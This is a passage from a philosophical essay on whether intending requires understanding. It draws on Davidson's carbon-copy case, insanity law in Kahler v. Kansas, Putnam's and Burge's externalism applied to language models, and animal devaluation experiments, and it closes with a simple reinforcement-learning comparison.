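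Shepherd and Carter report that Small, Thompson and Wolfson deny that the man is intentionally producing ten copies. One might say that he intentionally presses hard and hopes for ten copies, much as a lottery winner intentionally buys a ticket and hopes to win but does not win intentionally.

But the comparison is unfair to the man with the carbon paper, because if all ten copies come out, his own effort produced them. People often do difficult things intentionally even though they could easily have failed. An archer who hits a distant target on a windy day hits it intentionally, even if a slightly stronger gust would have spoiled the shot and she wasn't justified in being sure beforehand that she would hit it. By contrast, we usually don't say that someone knows something if they could easily have been wrong about it.

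A better defence of step 1 relies on the difference between doing something and having done it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a man can be crossing the road even if a car hits him as he steps off the kerb. Similarly, the writer may be making ten copies even if the last one turns out blank, and he can know that he is making ten while doubting that he will succeed. If that is all Anscombe requires, Davidson's case does not refute her. But then her principle no longer requires the agent to believe that he is succeeding.

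On either view, the man knows what he is trying to do. He knows what a legible copy is and how many he wants, and he presses hard because he thinks this may produce them. A child might press equally hard on the same pad because her teacher told her to, without knowing there is carbon paper underneath. If she made ten legible copies, she would not have made them intentionally. Neither she nor the man believes that ten copies are appearing, so the lack of that belief cannot be what distinguishes them. They differ because the man pressed hard in order to make copies, which the child could not have done because she had no thought of copies.

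The dependence reading can therefore replace step 1 with the weaker premise that anyone who does something intentionally either knows she is doing it or is doing something else in order to bring it about. Nobody can press hard in order to make copies without some idea of what a copy is. The conclusion in step 3 still follows, although the idea required may be slight, since people often aim at things through concepts they only partly grasp.

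### Does intending involve believing?

Davidson's example is part of a wider dispute about whether a person who intends to do something must believe that she will do it. Dichter lists Anscombe, Gilbert Harman, David Velleman and Kieran Setiya among the defenders of the view that intention involves belief. Setiya's entry on intention in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is a useful guide to the dispute, though he takes a side in it.

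The British philosopher Paul Grice pointed out in 1971 that it is odd to say "I intend to do it, but I might not do it". This is easy to explain if intending to do something involves believing that one will do it. People also express their intentions by saying "I am going to do it", which sounds like a statement of belief. But Grice did not think an intention was itself a belief. We normally want evidence before we believe something about the future, and we don't decide what to do by collecting evidence about what we will do. If deciding were a way of forming a belief, Grice said, it would be "a case of licensed wishful thinking". He thought that we infer what we will do from the state of our will and what we know of our abilities.

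Velleman holds that an intention is a kind of belief, an expectation that makes itself come true because the agent wants it to come true. He also holds that we have a general desire to know what we are doing, which gives us a motive to act as we expect to. Michael Bratman objects that such a desire would also give us a motive to fulfill expectations that are not intentions. For example, a man who expects to trip over a step would have a motive to trip over it.

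Velleman and Harman answer Grice's worry about evidence by saying that a belief can be justified if there will be enough evidence for it once the agent has formed it. If I know that I intend to go to the shop and that my intentions of this kind are effective, I have good evidence that I will go. Critics reply that this makes an intention too much like an act of faith. Someone could believe without any evidence that he will leap across a chasm, because believing it would carry him over. Setiya suggests that we may form such beliefs without prior evidence when we know how to do the thing, which would cover going to the shop but not an untried leap.

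Bratman denies that intending to do something requires believing that one will succeed. Setiya's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who intends to post his bills on the way to work but, knowing he is forgetful, does not believe that he will. Defenders of the belief requirement sometimes say that he intends only to try. That reply works better for the carbon copies than for the bills, because a forgetful man may not believe that he will even try. It also implies, awkwardly, that if he tried and failed, he would have done everything he intended.

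Setiya has weakened the belief requirement to deal with cases like these. In his version, quoted in Sinhababu's *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything* (2013), someone who is doing a thing intentionally must believe that he is doing it, or be more confident of it than he would otherwise be, or be doing it by doing other things that meet this condition. The man with the carbon paper meets the condition because he believes that he is pressing hard. But so does Searle in the robot, who raises the arm by copying a squiggle and believes that he is copying it. Setiya offers the condition as necessary, not sufficient, so he does not have to say that Searle raises the arm intentionally. But the condition cannot explain why Searle doesn't. The explanation has to be that Searle isn't copying the squiggle in order to raise the arm, and could not be, because he has no idea that there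 is an arm to raise.

Bratman's own theory also supports a link between intention and comprehension, even though he rejects the link between intention and belief. He thinks of intentions as parts of plans, which usually start incomplete. The agent fills in a plan by choosing means and avoiding commitments that conflict with it. A woman who intends to visit the zoo on Thursday has to work out how to get there, and she should turn down an invitation to lunch on the other side of town. She can do this while doubting that she will make it to the zoo, but she needs some idea of what visiting the zoo involves to tell what would help and what would get in the way.

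### Two killers and a dog

Criminal courts have to separate kinds of understanding because defendants sometimes lack one kind and keep another. The most influential test of insanity in the English-speaking world goes back to the case of Daniel M'Naghten. According to Psychiatric Times' *Daniel M'Naghten* (2023), he shot Edward Drummond, private secretary to the British prime minister Sir Robert Peel, mistaking him for Peel. Like Oedipus, M'Naghten did not know who his victim was. He intentionally shot the man in front of him, but he did not intentionally shoot the prime minister's secretary.

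M'Naghten's defence did not depend on his mistake about whom he was shooting. According to Casemine's report of the case, Chief Justice Tindal asked the jury whether M'Naghten had "the use of his understanding" at the time, so as to know that he was doing something wrong or wicked. Tindal was asking about moral understanding, since a man who mistakes his victim's identity still knows that he is shooting someone.

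Later in 1843, the judges answered questions from the House of Lords about insanity, and their answers became the M'Naghten rule. The rule excuses a defendant only if a defect of reason, caused by disease of the mind, left him not knowing "the nature and quality of the act he was doing", or knowing this but not knowing that the act was wrong. The two limbs correspond to practical and moral understanding, and the wording of the second implies that a person can have practical understanding without moral understanding.

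Kansas followed the rule for more than a century but dropped the second limb in 1995. Since then, a defendant there can use mental illness to show that he lacked the intent required for the crime, but not knowing that the act was wrong is no longer grounds for acquittal. James Kahler, who had killed his estranged wife, her grandmother and his two daughters, argued that the Constitution required the second limb. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kahler v. Kansas* (2020) that it did not. The vote was six to three, according to SCOTUSblog's *Kahler v. Kansas* (2020).

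Breyer (2020) began his dissent in *Kahler v. Kansas* with two imaginary killers, both severely mentally ill. The first shoots a person he takes to be a dog. The second knows he is shooting a person but thinks a dog ordered him to. Under the traditional rule, neither is guilty. Under the Kansas rule, the state can convict the second killer but not the first, because only the second intended to kill a human being.

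Breyer thought this unjust because he could find no moral difference between the two men, but neither he nor the majority denied that their intentions differed. Kagan wrote that a defendant who could not comprehend what he was doing, such as one who did not understand what a gun does, could not form the required intent. This is close to the dependence reading. She also said that a man who kills because he believes God has ordained the sacrifice knows what he is doing. The justices' disagreement about whom the state may punish makes sense only if a person can intend to kill without knowing that killing is wrong.

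Breyer cited evidence that cases like his second killer's are much more common than cases like the first's. Professors of criminal and mental health law had told the Court that mental illness typically changes people's motives for forming intentions but does not prevent them from forming them. For example, someone may attack a neighbour because he falsely believes that the neighbour is about to kill him, while knowing that he is attacking a person. Breyer also wrote that a lion that stalks and kills its prey acts intentionally but breaks no criminal law.

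Breyer argues that older lawyers used words like "intention" to include moral blame, which modern lawyers treat separately, so their judgments can seem to say that a man who cannot tell good from evil has no intentions. In 1724 Edward Arnold was tried for shooting Lord Onslow, who he believed had bewitched him. Justice Tracy told the jury that a man "deprived of his reason, and consequently of his intention" could not be guilty. The majority read this as a statement about intent in the modern sense, while Breyer took it to mean that Arnold lacked a wicked intention but had an ordinary one. Breyer's reading fits the testimony better, since a witness said that when he asked Arnold whether he had intended to kill Onslow, Arnold said yes. Tracy had also said, just before the remark about intention, that Arnold's wilful shooting was proved.

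Philosophers who think that intention involves a judgement about value need not disagree. Frey (2023) separates two requirements that Anscombe's successors have debated, that an agent must know what he is doing and that he must see it as good. She reports that Setiya, Thompson and Velleman accept only the first, while Davidson accepts only the second. Even on Davidson's view, the second killer can intend the killing, because he sees something good in obeying the dog, even if he is appallingly wrong about what is good.

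The first killer's case supports the dependence reading less than it appears to. He knows what people are and what it is to kill one. He does not intend to kill a person because he has a false belief about who is in front of him, so he is more like the man sawing Smith's plank than like Searle in the robot. Kagan's defendant is closer to Searle, because he does not understand what a gun does and may have no idea that squeezing the trigger could kill anyone. The courts do not need to distinguish the two defendants, because neither intended to kill a person.

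These cases therefore give us reason to require only practical understanding for intention, and only enough of it that the agent has some idea of what it is aiming at. The second killer has such an idea despite lacking moral understanding, as does the man with the carbon paper, who is not confident that he is succeeding. Linguistic understanding is harder to judge, because all of these agents except Breyer's lion are people who can speak. But when one of them fails to intend something, it is never because he does not know what a word means. To argue from the robot's lack of understanding to its lack of intention, Searle has to show that it has no idea what it is to raise an arm, and the fact that it does not understand Chinese is not enough to show this.

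## Intending with concepts one only partly understands

People who open pension accounts or agree to gallbladder surgery surely intend to do so, even if they can't say much about pensions or gallbladders. If intending something required a full understanding of it, most adults would intend far less than they think they do. So a defender of the dependence reading has to say how little understanding is enough. In the 1970s, the American philosophers Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge argued that other people can make up for much of what a speaker or thinker doesn't understand.

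### An elm for the garden

Putnam admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech. He had the same idea of both, that of a common deciduous tree. He still thought his word "elm" applied only to elms. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, explain why this is plausible. If someone like Putnam points to an elm and says "This is a beech", we take him to have said something false. But the elm fits his idea of a beech, so his idea can't be what makes the sentence false.

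Putnam explained this by a division of linguistic labour. Many people buy and wear gold, but few can test whether a ring is gold, and the rest rely on those few. In the same way, a speaker can use "elm" to refer to whatever trees experts would call elms.

Suppose that a woman who knows no more about trees than Putnam decides to plant an elm, because her grandmother had one. Her intention comes to be about elms as follows:

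1. She supplies the commitment. She has settled on planting a tree, and she knows what it is to plant one.
2. She also supplies a rough idea of an elm, as a kind of tree that people call "elm" and that differs from a beech.
3. Botanists and nursery workers supply the ability to tell elms from beeches, which she relies on when she asks for an elm and takes what they give her.
4. Her community supplies the established use of "elm" for elms, so a worker who hands her a beech has made a mistake.
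5. She therefore carries out her intention only if the tree she plants is an elm.

Suppose a woman who can't tell an elm from a beech intends to plant an elm. If the nursery gives her a beech, she will plant it and be satisfied. She will not have done what she intended, although the tree matches everything she had in mind. A shopper who buys pork chops by mistake can find his error by reading his list, but she needs someone who knows trees. Once she is told, she will say that the nursery sold her the wrong tree, not that the beech will do because it is what she meant by "elm".

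Putnam also imagined Twin Earth, a planet almost exactly like ours. Suppose people there call beeches "elms" and elms "beeches". The woman's double on Twin Earth has the same rough idea and fond memories, and she too asks the nursery for an "elm", but she intends to plant a beech. The two women understand equally little about trees, so their understanding cannot explain why they intend different things.

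### The patient's mistake

The woman's idea of an elm is incomplete but not wrong, whereas the patient in Burge's best-known example, from 1979, gets a concept wrong. He has had arthritis in his ankles for years and becomes convinced that he now has it in his thigh too. His doctor tells him that this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. According to a review of Burge's *Foundations of Mind* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the patient gives up his view and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

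Burge then imagines the same patient, with the same body and history, in a community where people use "arthritis" for a wider range of ailments, including the one in his thigh. Notes in the MIT Open Learning Library quote Burge's conclusion that in this community the patient lacks some, and probably all, of the beliefs about arthritis that we would ordinarily credit him with. His beliefs differ because other people use the word differently. Burge thought philosophers had oversimplified by requiring a person to fully understand a content in order to have a belief or other attitude with that content. Philosophers call views like his and Putnam's externalism because they hold that things outside a person's mind help determine what her thoughts or words are about.

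Before his appointment, the patient intends to have his arthritis treated. He has many true beliefs about his stiff ankles, but he also falsely believes that arthritis can occur in the thigh. The doctor makes the diagnosis, and medical usage determines which conditions count as arthritis. She fulfills his intention if she treats his ankles, even if he leaves believing that his thigh needed treatment too. Treating only his thigh would not fulfill it, even if he were satisfied with the result.

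He also had a more specific intention, to have the arthritis in his thigh treated, which nobody can carry out because he has no arthritis there. But it was still an intention. He went to the surgery because of it, and he replaced it with a better one when he learned that it was impossible to carry out.

One could resist Burge by saying that the patient has a private concept that covers ailments of both joints and thighs. He would then understand exactly what he intends, and even a very strict version of the dependence reading would survive. But then the doctor has corrected only his vocabulary, and he could reply that he does have what he calls arthritis. He doesn't say this, because he thinks she has told him something about his illness. Similarly, the woman who got a beech doesn't think she got what she wanted.

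McKinsey, in *Curing Folk Psychology of 'Arthritis'*, thinks Burge's argument falls far short of establishing what philosophers on both sides have taken from it. But few philosophers in the early 21st century denied Burge's general thesis, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*. The more modest claim that people can intend to treat a disease they misunderstand does not depend on all the details of Burge's argument.

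### Half-understood beliefs

To account for how people hold ideas they only half understand, Dan Sperber (1997), in *Intuitive and Reflective Beliefs*, distinguishes two ways of believing something. A person uses an intuitive belief freely as a premise, without thinking about where it came from. She holds a reflective belief inside another belief that supports it, such as the belief that a reliable person said it.

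His example is a girl called Lisa, who hears her science teacher say that there are millions of suns in the universe. Until then she had thought "Sun" was the name of one object. She trusts the teacher, so she comes to believe that there are millions of "suns", whatever he means by that. She can think about the concept and draw some conclusions, such as that there are many suns, but she can't yet use it to think about stars. In Cognition and Culture's *Believing Maurice Bloch on doubting, doubting him on believing*, Sperber gives the example of Bill, who knows little economics but believes that a budget deficit is bad. Bill may believe this firmly, but he has little idea what follows from it.

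Sperber writes about beliefs, but intentions can have the same structure. Suppose Bill decides to help bring the deficit down. His plan starts out incomplete, like most of the plans Bratman describes. He can't work out by himself which taxes or spending cuts would help, but he can ask an economist he trusts and vote accordingly. He knows whom to ask because of his vouching belief. He can plan with a concept he barely grasps, as long as he knows where to get help and can recognise advice when he hears it.

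### A sentence learned by heart

Sperber says that Lisa is not repeating words without understanding them, "as she might a Latin formula". A person who does repeat a formula this way shows how far one can rely on others.

Suppose a man at a dinner in Budapest stands up and recites a Hungarian sentence he has memorised from a recording, not knowing that it means "I will pay for everyone". He intends to utter the sentence, and if he knows that it is a sentence, he may also intend to say whatever it means. But it doesn't follow that he intends to say that he will pay. Similarly, someone who intends to carry home whatever is in a sealed box does not thereby intend to carry home a clock, even if the box contains one. By Anscombe's test, the man did not make the offer intentionally, because if the other guests ask him why he offered to pay, he will answer that he didn't know he had.

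The woman planting the elm also relies on others for the meaning of her word, but her rough idea of an elm guides what she does. She chooses a spot with room for a tree, and she would send back a rose bush. Nothing the man does depends on the sentence being about money; he would have recited a remark about the weather the same way.

If a friend tells him what the sentence as a whole means, he can intentionally use it to offer to pay, without learning Hungarian or knowing which word means "pay". Before that, he lacked practical understanding of what he would be doing by speaking.

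Searle's man in the Chinese room is like the reciter before his friend explains the sentence. Even if he knew that his symbols were answers, he could intend only to give whatever answers they expressed. But if he knew that a certain symbol moved a lever, he could intend to move the lever, because he knows roughly what levers are.

### Searle's reply

Searle thinks that meaning is in the head, even in examples like Putnam's. In *Are meanings in the head?*, a chapter of his book *Intentionality* (1983), he claims that language relates to reality because speakers relate it, and that they can do this because their minds have intentionality. In an interview that Man Without Qualities posted in 2012 as *Searle on externalism*, he defends internalism, the view that what is in the mind is enough to determine the conditions of satisfaction of its states.

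Searle responds to the elm example by pointing out that Putnam's concepts of elm and beech differ, since Putnam knows that elms are not beeches. This is true, but it does not explain which trees the woman intends to plant, because her double on Twin Earth also knows that elms are not beeches. An internalist can add that the woman intends to defer to experts in her community. She means to plant a tree of the kind they call "elm", and this thought is in her head.

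Searle treats water similarly. In the interview, he suggests that water is anything that is the same liquid as whatever is causing "this visual experience". If two people think this while looking at different liquids, their thoughts are about different liquids, because each thought refers to the thinker's own experience. Wenzel's *Searle Versus Putnam* reports Searle's view that a person and his double on Twin Earth are physically alike but have mental states with different contents.

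This reply works better for the woman than for Burge's patient. Before his appointment, the patient thought he knew what arthritis was, and he had no thought of leaving the matter to experts. He was disposed to accept correction from a doctor. Searle could count this disposition among the mind's resources, but it is not an intention to defer. The reply also has difficulty with young children, who use words successfully before they have any idea of an expert or a linguistic community.

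If we accept the reply, it saves a weak form of the dependence reading. The woman may not understand what distinguishes an elm, but she understands the description "a tree of the kind that experts call 'elm'". Everyone who intends something would then understand at least one description of what they intend. This requires much less than Searle's case against the robot might suggest. A robot that represented its arm only as "the thing this command moves" would understand its arm about as well as the woman understands elms. Searle would have to deny that the robot represents anything at all, which takes him back to the common-source reading.

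### Can a machine defer?

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce similar text. A model trained only on text has never seen an elm, but some people who talk about elms haven't seen one either. If people can borrow the meaning of "elm" from others, perhaps a model can too.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever take up this possibility in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021). They start from the philosopher Saul Kripke's view that what a name refers to depends on the history of its use. They argue that an AI system's words can refer, but according to Mandelkern and Linzen, they think the standard theories are too human-centred to apply without changes to such systems. Mandelkern and Linzen think the standard theories may already be enough.

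Their example is Luke, a logic student who has read one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which wrongly credits him with Kurt Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the claim, he is still talking about Peano, and so says something false, even though the one substantial thing he believes about Peano is true only of Gödel. He refers to Peano because he learned the name from people whose use of it goes back to Peano. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, their marks would not refer to anyone. The question is whether a model trained on the sentence Luke read resembles Luke or the ants.

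Mandelkern and Linzen say this depends on whether the model belongs to the linguistic community. They consider the suggestion that membership requires intending to use words as the community does. This intention could be implicit, as it would have to be in a child who has never thought about reference. They leave open whether language models have it. They mention that people readily describe a robotic arm as intending to pick up a cup, but Searle would attribute this to the same habit that makes us say an automatic door "knows" when to open.

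They also imagine Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth. His only contact with the world is a screen that responds to his brainwaves, and he learns to use it to send messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most people would probably accept that Izzy can refer to Peano. His case is good evidence that isolation doesn't prevent someone from borrowing a word's meaning. But Izzy is a human who presumably wants to get out, so he has the kind of mental states that Searle denies to machines.

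*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) replies that externalism still requires intentions, though a speaker can intend to refer to something while knowing nothing about its nature. Kripke himself required such an intention of anyone who picks up a name from others. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) reports a similar requirement in Putnam and calls for experiments on whether models can defer to human speakers in the right way.

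One such experiment, based on Burge's patient, is to correct a model's use of a word and see whether it changes its usage. Accepting the correction would not be enough to show that the model defers to experts, because it might change its usage whenever anyone objected. The patient accepts his doctor's correction because he thinks she knows more about arthritis than he does, and he would probably not accept it from a stranger.

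According to *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), Koch argued in 2025 for a way around Kripke's requirement: text from a language model can inherit its reference from the training data through a mechanism that preserves reference, at least for proper names and some general terms. If no intention is needed, a model's word "elm" may refer to elms, but this is no evidence that the model intends anything. The word on the woman's shopping list also refers to elms, and a list has no intentions. If Kripke's requirement holds, we would have to know that the model can intend something before we could say that it defers. Deference therefore cannot show that a machine has intentions, but it does show that a machine with intentions could aim at elms without knowing more about them than Putnam did.

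## Goal-directed action in animals without language

A dog that scratches at the back door can't say it wants to go out, but few owners doubt that it does. When Searle dismisses the robot that behaves exactly like a person, he contrasts it with apes, monkeys and dogs. He says we naturally credit these animals with intentional states because we can't make sense of their behaviour otherwise, and because we can see from their eyes, noses and skin that they are "made of stuff similar to our own". So we assume that mental states lie behind their behaviour, and that mechanisms like ours produce those states.

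Searle is explaining why we make this assumption, not arguing that it is true. But the contrast with the robot would be pointless if he thought we were as wrong about dogs as about thermostats. So on his view, a creature can have intentional states without understanding language. It doesn't follow that animals have intentions, since a dog could feel hungry and see a bowl without ever doing anything in order to eat.

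Searle's first reason is also rather loose, because people can make sense of almost anything by assuming it has a mind. Experimental psychologists have looked for stricter evidence, often by studying rats pressing levers.

### Two criteria

Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, restate a proposal they first made in 1990. We should explain an animal's action by its mental states only if experiments show that the action comes from a desire and an instrumental belief, working together rationally. An instrumental belief is a belief that doing something brings about a result, for example that pressing a lever produces food. This gives two criteria:

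- The action must depend on what the animal knows about its result. If pressing stops making any difference to whether food arrives, and the animal learns this, it should press less.
- The action must depend on how much the animal wants the result now. If it goes off the food, it should press less, even before it has pressed the lever again and found out what happens.

If Anscombe's poisoner learns that the pipe to the house is closed, he must stop pumping or find another reason to pump. Similarly, an experimenter can remove a rat's reason for pressing a lever and see whether it stops, even though nobody can ask the rat why it is pressing.

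Heyes and Dickinson test for beliefs and desires, not for the kind of commitment the woman has when she settles on visiting the zoo on Thursday. A rat that presses a lever in order to get food is aiming at food, even if it never settles on anything in advance, and aiming is the part of intention that Searle's robot is supposed to lack.

### Spoiling the food

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food and gave them another type for free. The rats received the two foods on separate days in the first experiment and alternately within each session in the second. According to Perez and Dickinson (2019), in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*, the experimenters then removed the lever and made the rats ill after they ate one of the foods, until they refused it. This was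 the food they had pressed for in the experimental group and the free food in the control group. The experimenters then returned the lever, but pressing it no longer produced any food.

Both groups had been ill and had come to dislike something they used to like. They differed only in whether it was the food they had worked for. In both experiments, the rats that disliked the food they had worked for pressed less than the control rats. A later test confirmed that the two groups' aversions were about equally strong.

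The experimenters withheld the food during the test because a rat that received spoiled pellets might learn from them that pressing now had a nasty result. The rat had learned separately that pressing produced these pellets and that the pellets were disgusting. With no pellets in the test, it had to combine what it already knew. Perez and Dickinson report that later researchers found the same effect in monkeys and humans.

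Other experiments test the first criterion, that the action must depend on what it brings about. In one from 1998, which Perez and Dickinson also describe, rats had a one in twenty chance of getting food with each press. The experimenters then added free food, which had the same chance of arriving in each second without a press. For some rats, the free food was the same as the food they were pressing for, so they no longer gained anything by pressing. For others, it was different, so pressing was still the only way to get the food they had been earning. The rats given the different food pressed more. Eating free food takes time, which could itself reduce pressing, but both groups received free food, so this doesn't explain the difference.

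### Knowing that the food is bad

*Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes earlier studies in which thirsty rats pressed a lever for sugar solution and then had an injection that made them ill. After a single bout of illness, the rats pressed less only if they had tasted the solution again before they returned to the lever, and so found out that they now disliked it.

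Robert Rescorla had found that rats worked less for a food they had been put off, even without tasting it again. To explain the conflict, Balleine and colleagues trained sixteen rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for the sugar solution. Eight had the injection immediately afterwards, and eight had it six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar. Before the injections, the two groups had performed the second action at nearly the same rate, 6.9 and 6.5 times a minute. In a test without sugar, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less than the others, but they did not perform the first action less. In another experiment, tasting the solution again reduced the first action but not the second.

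Balleine and colleagues favour the explanation that two processes are at work. The action closest to the food partly reflects a learned reaction to signals of food, which weakens once the food has made the rat ill. The earlier action depends on how good or bad the rat has found the food. If they are right, a rat that works less for food that has made it ill is not always acting on a belief about what its action produces. The earlier action is better evidence of such a belief.

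### When pressing becomes a habit

In a 1985 paper, Dickinson argued that "the same activity can be either an action or a habit", depending on the animal's training. A rat that has pressed a lever for food for long enough may keep pressing after the food is spoiled, even though it would now refuse to eat it. Dickinson attributed this to the rat's experience during long training rather than the amount of training itself. A well-practised rat presses so steadily that it no longer notices that pressing more brings more food.

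Perez and Dickinson support this explanation by comparing two ways of rewarding rats. On a ratio schedule, each press has the same chance *n* of producing food, so a rat that presses at rate *B* gets food at rate *Y = nB*. If one press in ten pays off, raising the rate from 30 to 60 presses a minute raises the reward from about 3 pellets a minute to about 6. On an interval schedule, food becomes available only after some time has passed, like nectar in a flower that refills. A common formula for this is *Y = B/(tB + a)*, where *t* is the average wait and *a* depends on the experiment. If *t* and *a* are both 1 and time is measured in minutes, 30 presses a minute earn 0.97 pellets and 60 earn 0.98, so pressing twice as fast makes almost no difference.

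Early attempts to find the devaluation effect all used interval schedules and failed. In 1983 Dickinson and his colleagues compared interval and ratio schedules directly, matching the chance of food per press. Spoiling the food reduced pressing only in rats trained on the ratio schedule. But interval training doesn't always produce habits. Rats trained with a choice between two levers, each giving a different food, still pressed a lever less after its food was spoiled, even when only that lever was present during the test.

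An overtrained rat has the same kind of brain as any other rat and presses the lever with the same movement. But we hesitate to say that it presses in order to get pellets, because it would press whether or not it wanted them.

This may be too strict as a general test of intention. A woman who locks her front door every morning may turn the key out of habit even on a day when she knows the lock is broken. The same habit makes her turn the key on other days, yet she still locks the door intentionally. *Two kinds of purposive action* argues that there are at least two kinds of purposive action, which need different models of explanation. If so, a rat that fails the devaluation test may still have some sort of purpose, and passing the test is more informative than failing it.

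### Chicks that chased their food away

Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, tested forty hungry chicks in a straight runway with a food cup. As a chick walked, photocells tracked it and a motor moved the cup in the same direction. For twenty chicks, the cup moved half as far as they did, so they could reach it by walking further than usual. For the other twenty, it moved twice as far as they did. If one of these chicks stood 10 centimetres from the cup and walked 10 centimetres towards it, the cup would end up 20 centimetres away. If the chick instead walked 10 centimetres away from it, the cup would catch up.

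The chicks had ten trials a day for ten days. Those in the easier condition reached the food within a minute in 94 per cent of trials when everything they could see moved with the cup, and in 99 per cent when only the cup moved. Those in the harder condition did so in 22 and 35 per cent of trials. Most of these chicks kept running after the cup and driving it away. When Hershberger turned the motor off, all the groups reached the food in at least 96 per cent of trials.

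Hershberger describes chicks that walked away from the food cup, pecking at the wall "with pretended interest", and then turned and lunged at the cup. This behaviour is easy to read as the work of a mind. He concludes that a chick intends to see the food get closer and that its muscles respond automatically to the difference between what it sees and what it wants to see. A thermostat works in much the same way, and Searle would say that it has no intentions, so on his view this mechanism alone does not show that a chick has them.

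Heyes and Dickinson treat behaviour like this as evidence that the animal has no instrumental belief. If a chick ran towards food because it believed that running would get it there, it should have stopped after enough failures. The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff objected that the chicks did reach the food in about 30 per cent of trials, which might be enough to sustain the belief. Heyes and Dickinson reply with the case of a pigeon that had learned to peck at a visual signal for food. When the experimenters withheld food every time it pecked, it eventually stopped. Not pecking brought the food back, which made the bird start pecking again. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials, which is hard to explain by any belief that pecking produces food.

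The pigeon is better evidence than the chicks. Five of the chicks did much worse than the 30 per cent figure suggests, reaching the food in fewer than one trial in ten. But food stayed put in their home cages, so they had some reason to keep expecting it to. And a chick with a bad method may still be aiming at food, just as the shopper who took pork chops was trying to buy bacon.

One chick did much better, succeeding in 54 of its last 60 trials. It sidestepped along the runway with its head up until it was facing a piece of glitter tape above the cup, then put its head down and ate. Hershberger thinks it was following a fixed pattern of steps while ignoring the cup, and when it looked down too early it chased the cup like the others. To find out whether it was sidestepping in order to eat, he would have had to spoil its food and see whether it still sidestepped.

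### Allen and Bekoff's wider criticism

Allen and Bekoff also doubted that any such experiment could settle whether an animal has beliefs. Scientists never test a hypothesis by itself, because they can always save it by changing another assumption. If a rat presses the lever as much as before after its food is spoiled, perhaps it has no belief about the lever, or perhaps the experimenters did not change what it wants. Heyes and Dickinson accept this and give an example. Making rats thirsty instead of hungry affects how hard they work for sugar solution only if they have previously tasted both the solution and food pellets while thirsty, so an experimenter could wrongly assume that the switch alone had changed how much they want it.

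They still insist that researchers must say when they would give up an explanation in terms of beliefs and desires. Otherwise we could explain a sunflower's turning towards the sun in the same way. This is a sound rule for deciding what to believe about animals, but an animal that fails every test might still have beliefs the tests didn't reveal.

Allen and Bekoff also complained that the method took too little account of how animals live in the wild. Heyes and Dickinson answer that natural surroundings are the worst place to find out whether an animal knows what its actions do. There, a chick that runs towards food will reach it whether or not it knows that running brings it closer, because its behaviour evolved in places where food stays put. To find out whether the chick knows this, an experimenter has to put it somewhere running towards food doesn't work.

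### Can a rat believe anything?

Some philosophers would object to talking about a rat's beliefs. Descartes argued in 1637 that animals do not think, partly because they have no language. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds*, by thinking he seems to have meant having thoughts that one entertains or is suddenly struck by. A rat could know what a lever does without having such thoughts, so his argument does not rule out an instrumental belief.

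Davidson's argument does. The man making carbon copies need not believe that he is succeeding, but Davidson thought that no one could believe anything at all without language. He argued in 1975 that:

1. A creature can have beliefs only if it has the concept of belief.
2. A creature can have the concept of belief only if it can interpret what others say.
3. So a creature without language has no beliefs.

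The first step depends on the idea that a believer must understand that it could be mistaken. If the argument is sound, rats have no instrumental beliefs. If acting intentionally requires such beliefs, it also requires linguistic understanding. Searle could then argue directly from the robot's failure to understand language to its lack of intentions.

In *Making sense of animals*, Hurley argues that an animal can act for its own reasons even if those reasons work only in a particular context, on what she calls "islands of practical rationality". She accepts that the animal must be able to make mistakes and that its reasons must be connected with one another. But she thinks that also requiring it to be able to use what it knows in every kind of reasoning would overintellectualise the mind.

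The rats in the devaluation experiment seem to fit her description. Their knowledge of the lever combines with their new dislike of the pellets to change what they do, although they could not use that knowledge in an argument about levers in general. They can also be wrong. The control rats press at first because they expect food that no longer comes, and rats in this situation gradually stop. The rat surely does not know what a mistake is, as Davidson could point out, but it is not clear why it would need to know this to expect food. A toddler who reaches for an empty biscuit tin expects a biscuit, even if she has not yet learned to think about expectations.

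### Two programs at the lever

A simple computer program can pass the devaluation test. Perez and Dickinson note that researchers increasingly describe goal-directed learning in terms of reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies programs that learn from rewards. Suppose two such programs control simulated rats. Each chooses between pressing a lever and grooming, and always takes the option with the higher value. Grooming is worth 1. Pressing produces a pellet half the time, and a pellet is worth 10.

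The first program stores a single value for each action. After enough training, its value for pressing is about 5, the average reward per press. After each further press, it moves this value a tenth of the way towards the reward it just received. It does not record what the reward was.

The second program is model-based, meaning it stores what its actions lead to and works out the value of each action when it has to choose. It stores the chance that a press produces a pellet, 0.5, separately from the value of a pellet, 10. It multiplies them and also gets 5, so both programs press.

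Now we spoil the pellets while neither program is at the lever, so that a pellet is worth −4. The first program's value for pressing is still 5, because it changes only when the program presses. The second program multiplies 0.5 by −4 and gets −2, which is less than the value of grooming, 1, so it grooms instead.

Like Adams and Dickinson, we test both programs without delivering pellets, and we run a control in which some other food was spoiled. Each unrewarded press reduces the first program's value for pressing by a tenth, starting with a drop from 5 to 4.5. The value is 1.03 after 15 presses and 0.93 after 16, so the program stops. If the second program lowers its estimate of the chance of a pellet by a tenth each time, and its pellets are still worth 10, it will also stop after 16 presses.

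| Program | Presses after its own pellets are spoiled | Presses after another food is spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Stored value | 16 | 16 |
| Model-based | 0 | 16 |

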